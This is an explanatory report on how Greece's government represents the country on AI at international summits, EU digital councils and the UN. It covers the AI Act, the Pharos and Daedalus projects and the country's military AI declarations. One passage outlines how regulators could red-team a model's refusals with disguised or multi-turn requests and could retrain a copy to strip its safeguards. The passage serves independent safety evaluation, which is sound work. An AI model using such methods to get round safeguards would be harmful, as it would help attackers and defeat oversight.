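# Dimitris Papastergiou and Greece at international AI summits and EU digital councils

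## Who speaks for Greece on AI abroad, and in which forums?

Dimitris Papastergiou, Greece's Minister of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence, represents the country in the Telecommunications Council, where EU digital ministers negotiate European law on AI. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis attends the international AI summits, and the foreign ministry deals with AI at the United Nations. A summit ends in a declaration without legal force, whereas a law that passes through the Council can bind every company selling AI in the EU.

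### The minister and his ministry

Papastergiou was mayor of Trikala, a city in central Greece, before he entered national government. He has been minister since 27 June 2023, when the Greek government (2023) published the decree appointing Mitsotakis's new cabinet. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, the ministry took its present form in July 2019, when the government renamed an existing Ministry of Digital Policy, Telecommunications and Media.

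The ministry's remit covers online public services, the government's computing cloud, cybersecurity, the land registry, telecommunications, the post and space. At the end of 2025 it had 109 digital projects under way with a total budget of €3.3 billion, according to Protothema's *The digital transformation of 2025 in Greece* (2025). Much of this work starts in Brussels. Under the EU's "once-only" principle, for example, people and businesses need not resubmit the same information to authorities in other member states. Papastergiou put this principle near the top of his agenda in a newspaper interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Greece advances digital transformation with AI, interoperability and cybersecurity measures*.

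The Ministry of Digital Governance had an AI department well before it added AI to its name. The Greek government's *Σύσταση Ειδικής Γραμματείας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης και Διακυβέρνησης Δεδομένων στο Υπουργείο Ψηφιακής Διακυβέρνησης* (2025), a decision signed by the prime minister and the ministers of finance and digital governance, created a Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance. The longer name came into use around the early summer of 2026. When an MP asked on 27 May why Greece ranked so low on AI and productivity, the ministry's written reply to parliament (2026) still used the old letterhead. By 10 July, Φεσσά (2026), in *Υπουργείο Ψηφιακής Διακυβέρνησης και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, was reporting a €10 million call for municipal projects under the new name, but the bill applying the EU's AI rules in Greece, which parliament passed that month, kept the old one.

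The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the committee that outlined Greece's national AI strategy has sat under Prime Minister Mitsotakis's office since November 2023. A Special Secretariat of Foresight helped the committee with the drafting. Under the national strategy, a committee drawn from several ministries has political oversight, and Papastergiou's ministry handles day-to-day coordination. The AI policy that Papastergiou presents abroad therefore often began in the prime minister's office.

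Who speaks for Greece abroad depends on rank and subject. Heads of government go to summits, and Mitsotakis also sits in the European Council, where EU leaders set the Union's general direction but pass no laws. Papastergiou represents Greece at the EU digital councils, where digital legislation is made. Officials can stand in for politicians at some meetings. In June 2026 Konstantinos Karantzalos, the ministry's secretary general for telecommunications and post, represented it when EU research and space ministers discussed the next research programme, Horizon Europe 2028–2034 (General Secretariat of Telecommunications and Post, *Participation of the Secretary General of Telecommunications and Post, Mr. Konstantinos Karantzalos*, 2026). At the UN, Greek diplomats negotiate General Assembly resolutions on AI, which do not bind governments. Greece also held an elected seat on the Security Council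 in 2025 and 2026.

### The AI summits

The summits began in November 2023, when the British government invited 28 countries and the EU to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI models. Britain and South Korea held a second meeting in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The emphasis moved over time from catastrophic risk towards investment and wider access to the technology. Greece missed the first two summits and was represented only through the EU, which took part in its own right. The British list of governments at Bletchley includes six EU members (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) but not Greece, and Greece is not among the countries behind either the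 leaders' declaration or the ministers' statement from Seoul. Mitsotakis went to Paris, where Greece signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement), and he was on India's list of visiting leaders for New Delhi.

The host's officials draft a summit declaration, other governments' officials negotiate the wording in the weeks before the summit, and leaders or ministers endorse it at the end. The declaration is a political text that parliaments don't ratify and courts can't enforce, so a government that ignores one it signed risks little more than some embarrassment.

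Declarations are still useful because diplomats reuse agreed wording in later negotiations, where repeating a phrase is easier than negotiating a new one. The meetings also give a small country access to company heads and investors it would otherwise struggle to gather, and Greece used the Paris summit this way. In *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, a newsletter written from Paris that week, Koutsoumpas described the Greek message as a call for a bolder, faster Europe with better access to private capital, and listed Greek projects alongside it.

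### The Telecommunications Council

The Council works differently because the minister's vote commits the country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Civil servants and ambassadors from the 27 member states go through it line by line, ministers settle any remaining points, and the Council then has to agree a common text with the European Parliament. The AI Act took just over three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the Council's final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. Greece had no part in the Seoul declaration, but it had a vote in the Council on the AI Act, which now applies across the EU.

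Greece has a small vote in the Council of the EU. Most digital laws need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population, and Greece has a little over 2%. To block a law, a Greek minister needs at least three other governments that, together with Greece, represent more than 35% of the population. In a legislative negotiation, he can realistically get a clause changed or a deadline extended, and he does this by finding allies early, usually before the ministers meet.

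Policy debates come at an earlier stage. The government chairing the Council circulates a short paper with a few questions, and each minister answers in a speech of a few minutes. Ministers don't vote, but the Commission attends, often before it has written its proposal, and a request that many ministers repeat has a fair chance of appearing in the draft.

Any member state can also put forward an item under "any other business". It circulates a written note, which other governments can co-sign. Its minister then presents the idea, and colleagues and the Commission respond. For a small country this is the easiest way to raise a new subject. But the Council takes no decision on such items, and only the Commission can turn the idea into a legislative proposal.

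Greece will have a stronger position from 1 July to 31 December 2027, when it holds the Council presidency after Lithuania and its ministers chair most Council meetings, including those on telecommunications. The chair sets the agenda, drafts compromises and negotiates with the Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. In return, the other governments expect it to broker agreements and hold back its own demands.

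Papastergiou may not be in the chair during the presidency. The present government's term runs out in June 2027, according to Xinhua's *Greece announces limited cabinet reshuffle* (2026), so Greece will have to vote shortly before the presidency begins, if not sooner. The ministry is already planning around the election. In early November 2026, Δούνης (2026) reported in *Υπ. Ψηφιακής Διακυβέρνησης & ΤΝ* on the digital projects that the government wants to finish or advance before the vote. Meanwhile, the foreign ministry is preparing for the presidency. The June 2026 reshuffle made Tasos Chatzivasileiou its deputy minister for European affairs, and To Vima expected the presidency to be part of his job.

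### The AI Act and the AI Office

Most of these discussions centre on the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It requires sound data, documentation and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Companies that offer chatbots have a lighter duty to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, and similar disclosure rules apply to deepfakes. Most other software has no new obligations. National authorities enforce this part of the law. In mid-July 2026, Greece's parliament passed the act that gives the Greek authorities their powers, as iefimerida.gr's *AI Act* (2026) reported.

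General-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, come under separate rules. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

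No national minister can instruct the AI Office. Member states have representatives on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission. An article of the Greek bill, the Hellenic Parliament's *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689 του Ευρωπαϊκού Κοινοβουλίου και του Συμβουλίου*, covers the choice of Greece's representative. A government that wants the most powerful models treated more strictly or more leniently has to persuade the Commission or help change the law in the Council.

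### The strategy, Pharos and Daedalus

Greek speakers abroad usually support their case by citing a national AI strategy, an AI Factory called Pharos and a supercomputer called Daedalus. The three are at different stages, and speakers have sometimes overstated their progress.

The strategy is the oldest of the three. The government published *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* in 2024, and the OECD describes it as the first phase of a national strategy. It sets out eight principles, from respect for human dignity to international cooperation, and six flagship programmes. The programmes include a graduate school and research institute for AI, an online teaching platform, a shared collection of data on Greek language and culture, and a global forum on AI ethics. According to Koutsoumpas, two of the six, the AI Factory and the ethics forum, were under way by February 2025. The institutions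 for following up the rest took longer to develop. The blueprint called for an observatory to measure progress, and the bill of July 2026 still included measures to strengthen it.

Pharos belongs to an EU network of AI Factories, centres that give companies and researchers supercomputer time, data and support. The EU chose Greece among the first seven hosts in December 2024 and had named 19 AI Factories by October 2025. The €1.5 billion investment Koutsoumpas wrote of in Paris covers the whole first group of sites; the OECD puts Pharos itself at €30 million. Pharos focuses on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability and energy. On 15 December 2025 a parliamentary committee was still examining the ministry's bill to found a Hellenic AI Factory, according to the minutes in the Hellenic Parliament's *Πρακτικό* (2025). The bill became law that month and set up a company of that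 name, and by July 2026 the government was already amending the length of the company's first management period. Pharos has funding and a company behind it, but it was designed to run on Daedalus, so its usefulness to Greek firms depends heavily on that machine.

Greece advertised Daedalus in Paris while the supercomputer was still under construction. Koutsoumpas gave its planned speed as 60 petaflops, or 60 million billion calculations a second, and expected it to rank among the world's 30 most powerful supercomputers. The OECD lists the project as running from 2023 to 2026 at a cost of €42 million, 65% of it from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Daedalus is a good machine for national research but a modest one for the most advanced AI. At 60 petaflops, it would need more than five years of continuous running to perform the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses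 systemic risk. Training could take less time than that, because supercomputer ratings usually count high-precision arithmetic and AI training can use a coarser and much faster kind. But a single model of that size could still occupy the whole machine for months, and Daedalus also has to serve universities and small companies.

Daedalus also came late. Around the end of 2025, according to *Digital transformation in 2025*, the plan was to have the machine in place at the technology park in Lavrio, south-east of Athens, in the spring of 2026. It was not inaugurated until the autumn, and the General Secretariat of Telecommunications and Post announced the inauguration on 26 October, some twenty months after the Paris summit. A week later, Cretalive's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026) reported the minister's remarks on when Daedalus would start and who would have access to it, which suggests that ordinary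 users were still waiting. Greece is also short of people to use such machines. On 18 November, in remarks reported in iefimerida.gr's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026), Papastergiou called AI the great accelerator of the age and said that courses and training would have to change to fill a gap of tens of thousands of technology jobs.

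## What did Greece sign and say at the Paris summit and other international meetings?

Greece signed both declarations from the Paris summit in February 2025, one on civil AI and one on weapons. A year later it endorsed two more, at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and at the New Delhi summit. None of the four is legally binding.

### The Paris statement

The Paris statement has six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work and growth, environmental sustainability, and closer international coordination. Few of them come with specific tasks. A group of founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI projects. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, saw a need for others on AI and jobs, and reaffirmed UN plans for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue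 on how to govern it. The statement did not commit signatory governments to any deadline, spending target or reporting duty.

In a short paragraph on safety near the end of the statement, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise more work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", which mostly means misinformation. They don't mention dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Greece had missed both earlier summits, and this was the first statement in the series that it signed.

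Many people who work on AI safety disliked the result. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe their complaints in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led an international report on AI safety, had no slot in the official programme to present the report's conclusions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged governments not to sign. But long-standing critics of the focus on extreme risks were pleased, because the new agenda left room for bias and energy use.

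On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, officials in Brussels sent national delegations, including Greece's, the near-final text, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). This version had already been revised, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published after the summit has only one substantive change. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the later copy they only take note of discussions in other forums.

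Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, including Greece, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Bruun and colleagues count 62 states, so a few governments probably joined late. All 27 EU members are on the Canadian list, so Greece's signature is weak evidence of a distinctively Greek policy.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The US government gave no precise reason, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, but Vice-President JD Vance set out the administration's view in Paris, arguing that restricting AI now would protect incumbent companies and paralyse a very promising technology. A British government spokesperson, by contrast, said the text had too little on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Britain also cited national security,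 and the spokesperson denied that it was following the American lead.

### The Paris weapons declaration

France promoted a separate text on military uses of AI, the Paris weapons declaration. Mitsotakis was one of 27 leaders who endorsed it, according to the Permanent Mission of Greece to the UN's *Greece's Statement* (2025), a speech to an informal Security Council meeting that April. France later counted 28 supporting countries. As Greece summarized it, the leaders committed to develop and use military AI responsibly and within international law, take part in multilateral dialogue and encourage cooperation.

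France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, describes a more specific promise that governments would not authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

What the promise rules out depends largely on the word "completely". If a commander launches a drone over a defined area for two hours and its software picks the target, the commander has chosen the place and time, but nobody has approved that particular strike. The promise, as France describes it, doesn't settle whether the machine made the decision (the strict reading) or the launch order counts as human control (the loose one). France's own policy is more demanding, because the operator or commander must be able to check what the system proposes and set it aside. Greece did not sign the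 explanation to the UN in which France set out this policy.

Governments have argued over the same gap for years in Geneva, where experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular weapons. Some states want "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others say the right amount of human involvement varies with the circumstances. In 2025 most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they still disagreed on whether the laws of war already require such control or it is just a good way of complying with them.

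### What Mitsotakis said in Paris

When he arrived on 10 February, Mitsotakis called Greece one of the first countries with a coherent national AI strategy and one of seven in Europe to have won an AI Factory, according to Protothema's *Kyriakos Mitsotakis* (2025). He also promoted its pool of AI scientists and the data centres that foreign technology companies had built there. The AI Factory claim was accurate at the time, but calling Greece one of the first with a strategy was generous, since Canada had one in 2017 and France and Germany in 2018, while the Greek blueprint dates from 2024.

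He also spoke about harm. He said AI could bring a "productivity revolution", but the state had to find the areas where it should step in. The state news agency also reported this point in ANA-MPA's *Mitsotakis*. His only example was the effect of social media and AI-processed information on the mental health of children and teenagers.

The Greek exhibits were mostly public services. Carassava's *Greece positions itself as AI innovation leader* lists the land registry's contract checks, a government assistant called mAigov, a tourist guide called mAiGreece, the Pharos AI Factory and Kids Wallet, an app for parental controls and age checks. At the land registry, AI had reportedly cut the time to assess a property contract from three hours to under ten minutes, and the cost from €15 to €0.14. mAigov had handled more than 1.6 million exchanges with the public. The article doesn't explain who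 measured any of this, and its tone is promotional, close to that of a government brochure.

Greek firms and the consultancy Accenture worked on these services, but the technology was largely American, with Microsoft supplying the underlying AI through its Azure OpenAI service. On the same trip, Mitsotakis also met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and Börje Ekholm, who runs the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson.

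There is no known record of Papastergiou attending the Paris summit or describing Greek priorities there. This is a little odd, because several exhibits came from his ministry. The prime minister presented the ministry's work himself.

### New Delhi

Mitsotakis also represented Greece at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. To Vima's *Greek PM Mitsotakis Heads to India for AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented Greece as a bridge between Europe and the Global South. His speech on 19 February was more reflective than the remarks in Paris and focused less on Greek achievements.

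Mitsotakis (2026), in *Speech by Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis at the AI Impact Summit*, began by asking who gains from AI beyond the large technology companies and their shareholders. He argued that governments had to retrain workers and get AI tools to small businesses, and that fears about job losses were legitimate. He also said that public procurement rules from the industrial age were too slow for AI, and that ministries needed their own data infrastructure and skilled staff. In his view, countries would need to build "capable states" to win, because powerful models alone would not be enough.

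He called the protection of minors a top priority and said that Greece would soon announce a decision on banning their access to social media. If talks with the big technology companies produced nothing, he said, "the only solution will be regulation". But he also warned against excessive regulation that suppresses innovation, and against governments using technology to put pressure on trusted partners. He said Greece had partnerships with all the major cloud providers and was also building its own capacity through EU-backed projects. He named job losses, the concentration of computing power, digital addiction and misinformation as dangers, but did not mention the loss of control over advanced systems.

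Greece endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. ThePrint (2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reported more than 90.

Its wording helps to explain why so many governments could agree. National officials in Brussels again had a draft beforehand, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February. The draft has seven headings, which the Indian hosts called chakras, and lists initiatives under them, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI. The signatories mostly "recognise" these or "take note of" them, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something exists without supporting it. The draft repeats "voluntary" throughout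 and leans towards industry-led measures on security, so the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris had little to object to.

### Military AI at the United Nations and the REAIM conferences

On 4 April 2025, early in its Security Council term, Greece organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI with France and South Korea, with support from Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands. Arria-formula meetings are informal and let Council members discuss a subject without taking a decision.

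Ambassador Evangelos Sekeris suggested that the Council could write the responsible use of AI into the mandates of peace operations, so that missions use it to protect peacekeepers and civilians and to counter cyberattacks and disinformation. He also said the Council should consider "effective and realistic measures" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international security. The Secretary-General had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with new prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. Sekeris said Greece "takes note" of this call and was ready to discuss it. South Korea convened a formal Council debate on AI that September, again to exchange views rather than reach a decision.

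The fullest Greek account of the dangers is the *Contribution of Greece to the Report of the UN Secretary-General*, which the country's Permanent Mission to the UN submitted that spring. Only 31 member states sent the Secretary-General their views. Greece called the use of AI in nuclear command and decision support one of the most alarming challenges, and asked for human oversight of those decisions and strong cybersecurity. It also worried that generative AI in military equipment might invent its own solutions and adapt on the battlefield, and said this AI needs "clear operational boundaries". Greece feared an arms race, a lower threshold for starting wars, and the spread of these systems to terrorist groups, but it also saw benefits, such as more accurate targeting that could spare civilians.

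According to the same paper, Greece had supported the outcomes of the first two conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and had endorsed an American declaration on military AI and autonomy. The Hague statement had no legal force, as IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported, and neither did the American declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The Seoul document was also non-binding. It called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024).

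The third REAIM conference met in A Coruña in February 2026. Only around a third of the countries attending agreed to its declaration at first, and the United States and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Delegates said strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Greece among 45 endorsing countries. It does not list the EU members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia.

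REAIM (2026) is more practical than the Paris statement. It invites governments to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, train operators before they use a system, and name a national contact such as a chief responsible AI officer. It says that software supporting military decisions should assist human judgement and not replace it, though the degree of human involvement again depends on context. It also acknowledges that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, might outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi draft mentions either possibility.

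### The Council of Europe convention and the full list

Greece has not signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the only treaty in this field. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. No EU member state is listed separately as a signatory, so Greece's missing signature does not indicate reluctance. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its members under EU law, and the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and in October 2026 the database listed only the EU's.

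| Text | Date | Did Greece sign? | Who acted for Greece | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM statement, The Hague | February 2023 | Supported it | Not named | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No; the EU took part | Nobody | No |
| US declaration on military AI | November 2023 | Endorsed it, date not given | Not named | No |
| Seoul summit declaration | May 2024 | No; the EU took part | Nobody | No |
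| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened September 2024 | No; the EU signed and ratified | The EU | Yes, once in force, through the EU |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Supported it | Not named | No |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | Yes | Mitsotakis attended | No |
| Paris weapons declaration | February 2025 | Yes | Mitsotakis | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 on military AI | 1 December 2025 | Co-sponsored it | Greek diplomats | No |
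| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Yes | Not named | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Mitsotakis attended | No |

### Did Greek conduct follow the signatures?

Signing the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration probably committed Greece to little. Every EU government signed the first, and the second is unlikely to require much if the United States, China and Russia can all endorse it.

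The military texts are a better test because fewer governments signed them and some of their provisions can be checked. The leaders who endorsed the Paris weapons declaration promised multilateral dialogue, and less than two months later Greece was organising the April meeting in New York. The defence ministry also scheduled an international conference in Athens for 22 and 23 May 2025 on armed conflict and crisis management in the era of AI. In December, Greece co-sponsored General Assembly resolution 80/58, which set up three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva. The United States and Israel, two of Greece's closest security partners, voted against it, and disagreeing with them in public has a small diplomatic downside.

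Greece held back when other governments wanted to go further on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument on these weapons. Greece is not on the full list given by Bruun and colleagues, which includes 15 EU members, among them France, which had promoted the Paris weapons declaration. Greece was also not among the main co-sponsors of the General Assembly's separate resolution on autonomous weapons that December, though it didn't vote against it or abstain. Türkiye may be part of the reason. Greece's neighbour and rival is a large producer of armed drones, abstained on that resolution and is not one of the 42 states. Greek planners have reason to be wary of limits that Türkiye might not accept, but neither of the Greek papers from the spring of 2025 makes that argument.

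There is less evidence of what Greece has done at home. It told the UN that it had created the "necessary structures" in the defence ministry to deal with military AI but did not describe them, so it is hard to judge how close Greece is to having the legal reviews and audit trails in the A Coruña text. On the civil side, the signatories of the Paris statement wanted to avoid market concentration, while the services Greece exhibited at the same summit ran on Microsoft's platform. This does not breach the statement, which sets no limit that a government could exceed.

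## What has Greece asked of the EU on AI risk, regulation and computing capacity?

Greece wants the EU to test powerful AI systems itself instead of relying on their developers' assurances. Papastergiou asked for this at the Telecommunications Council in Brussels on 1 December 2026 and proposed that the AI Factories supply the computing power. He also asked for rules that don't burden European innovation one-sidedly, updated guidelines on elections, and a balanced spread of data centres across the EU. Greece's view on the most disputed change to the AI Act, a delay to the rules for high-risk uses, is much harder to establish.

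### What the minister said about risk

During Ireland's Council presidency, ministers held a policy debate on the security and resilience of AI. According to NewsIT (2026), Papastergiou said that governments cannot leave technology companies to decide "how much danger and risk our societies can withstand". He argued that Europe will make full use of AI only if citizens believe that "we can control it". Ta Nea (2026) and Δούνης reported the speech in much the same words, so the Greek press was probably working from a ministry statement. These accounts don't report how other ministers responded.

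He had made the argument about trust before. In July, while parliament was debating the Greek law that applies the AI Act, he said the discussion about AI was above all about trust (Enikos, 2026). The argument is only partly convincing. Enikos also points out that AI is already part of daily life for millions of people, often without their noticing, and few of them waited for proof of control before they used a chatbot or a translation app. Trust probably matters more when somebody else chooses the software, for example when a hospital uses AI in diagnosis or an office uses it to decide who gets a benefit. Patients and claimants who distrust such a system can complain, go to court or vote against the government that bought it.

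His point about who decides on risk applies to the EU's rules. The AI Act sets no figure for how much risk may remain after a developer has reduced a model's dangers. Under the code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025 as a way to comply with the Act, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them. The AI Office can challenge a company's judgement only if it has evidence.

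### How the AI Factories would help the AI Office

Under Papastergiou's proposal, the AI Factories would give the AI Office computing power to test the safeguards of AI systems and independently verify companies' assurances.

Suppose a developer says its model refuses to help anyone break into a power company's network. The testers would write several thousand requests for such help, some disguised as training exercises or spread over a long conversation. They could use a second model to vary the requests. Software would grade the answers, experts would check a sample, and the AI Office would compare the share of harmful answers with the developer's own figure.

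Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. To produce one token (a fragment of a word), a model performs roughly two operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, that it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 2 × 10^21 operations to produce 10 billion tokens, enough for a million test conversations of 10,000 tokens each. Greece's Daedalus would take a little over nine hours to do this at its planned speed of 60 petaflops. Machines run well below their rated speed on this kind of task, so several days is more realistic. Even a mid-sized AI Factory could therefore do useful testing.

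Access to the models is a bigger difficulty. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models (the values of all those parameters) on servers they control. Outside testers normally send requests to those servers, so most of the computing happens there. European supercomputers could still run the software that writes and grades the tests. They would be more useful for models whose weights anyone can download, and for deeper experiments, such as retraining a copy of a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Running a closed model at an AI Factory would require the developer to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, and the centre would need very good security to protect them from thieves and foreign intelligence services. The reported proposal does not address this.

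The AI Act already provides most of the legal powers. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or bring in independent experts. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, though the article doesn't mention model weights. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These powers are in force, so Papastergiou was asking for the means to use an existing law. Regulators can substantiate a concern much more easily if they can run their own tests.

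The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office's powers apply mainly after release, and extra computing power would not change that. A government that wants a say in how much risk society bears would presumably want to know a model's risks sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only with the companies' agreement.

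The AI Office would also need specialist staff. To test properly whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, it would need biologists to design the test and judge the answers, and AI Factories mostly employ computing specialists. The factories also exist to serve companies and researchers, who would lose any computing time the AI Office used unless the EU paid for more capacity. The Commission could probably arrange a small trial without new legislation, because the EU part-funds the supercomputers and has a say in who uses them. But for the closed models that most worry governments, a lack of staff and access is likely to limit the AI Office more than a lack of computing power.

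### What Luxembourg and Cyprus asked for

Luxembourg came closer to addressing the staffing problem. Its minister, Elisabeth Margue, called for more resources and expertise, citing the rapid development of AI models, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026). The Commission had already published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, which covers both the use of AI to automate cyberattacks and AI tools that help prevent them, according to Telecompaper's *EU rolls out AI cybersecurity action plan*.

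Cyprus sent a senior official, Stavri Ttofa, who focused on cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and cooperation in evaluating AI systems, according to Sigmalive (2026). She also presented a new Cypriot AI strategy that runs to 2032.

The three requests fit together quite well. No small member state can afford to test the most capable models alone, so each has an interest in a strong central body. Papastergiou named a resource that the EU already has, but his idea will not be put into practice unless the Commission takes it up.

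Greece took its hardest line that day on mobile satellite services, refusing to support the Council's negotiating position because it wanted the EU to assess the international coordination of radio frequencies first. Papastergiou was worried that islands, coasts and border areas might not get the services the EU was licensing, but Cyprus, an island country, supported the text.

### Simplifying and delaying the AI Act

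Greece is not known to have objected in this way to any recent change in the AI Act. On 1 December Papastergiou called for the Act to be applied effectively, within a coherent framework that would not place one-sided burdens on European innovation. This could mean that the EU should enforce the rules just as firmly against American and Chinese developers, so that the burden does not fall only on European companies. It could also mean lighter rules for European companies. The stricter reading fits better with his proposal for the AI Office, but the lighter one matches the direction of EU policy over the previous year.

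In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The AI part would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They could start as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters argued that companies still lacked the technical standards that would show them how to comply. Critics replied that job applicants and benefit claimants would go without the promised protection for longer.

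On 5 December 2025, ministers welcomed the package as a way to cut costs, especially for start-ups, but said simplification should not become deregulation or weaken essential protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). They also adopted conclusions on competitiveness, in which they acknowledged that the EU is not on track to meet its 2030 digital targets. The official summary doesn't attribute views to individual ministers.

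By June 2026 the main bargaining was over. In the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026), the Cypriot minister who had chaired the Council listed a May agreement on the AI Act among the achievements of the past six months. There is no known public record of Papastergiou requesting or opposing the delay at either meeting. Greece most likely went along with the majority, since it would probably have voiced any strong objections, as it did over satellites.

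In his earlier remarks, Papastergiou showed more interest in the power of large companies than in the details of the Act. At what appears to have been the Council of 6 December 2024, he called for joint EU initiatives to compel the big digital platforms to act, according to iefimerida.gr's *Papastergiou at EU Telecommunications Council*. CBN's *Research Deputy Minister attends EU Telecommunications Council* (2024) reported that the meeting that day dealt mainly with digital infrastructure and the 2030 targets. Around the same time, he spoke at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, which met that year at the OECD in Paris. He said there that the power of AI should reach everyone and not gather "in the hands of a few", according to infocom.gr (2024). The idea of using public supercomputers to check private companies fits with these remarks.

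### Data centres and elections

Greece's other request on computing concerns the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed EU regulation to expand data centres and cloud services. Ministers welcomed the plan in December 2025, before the Commission published its proposal. A year later, Greece asked for faster data centre permits, a balanced geographical distribution of infrastructure, and European technological sovereignty "without isolationism".

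Greece has a fairly clear interest in each of these requests. Europe's data centres cluster around a few north-western cities, including Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, so a rule that spread them more evenly would favour the south-east. The phrase about isolationism probably reflects Greece's reliance on American suppliers, since Microsoft's platform runs some of the government's best-known AI services. In June 2026, ministers discussed the technological sovereignty of public administrations. Several wanted to use public procurement to build demand for sovereign alternatives, and ministers also raised the need to avoid dependence on a single supplier. A strict version of that policy would be expensive for the Greek government.

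Cyprus again had interests similar to Greece's. It supported more European capacity but wanted the law to take account of limits on energy and water, and asked for equal access to the infrastructure. Greek islands and dry regions face some of the same limits, but the Greek position, as reported, was about speed and location.

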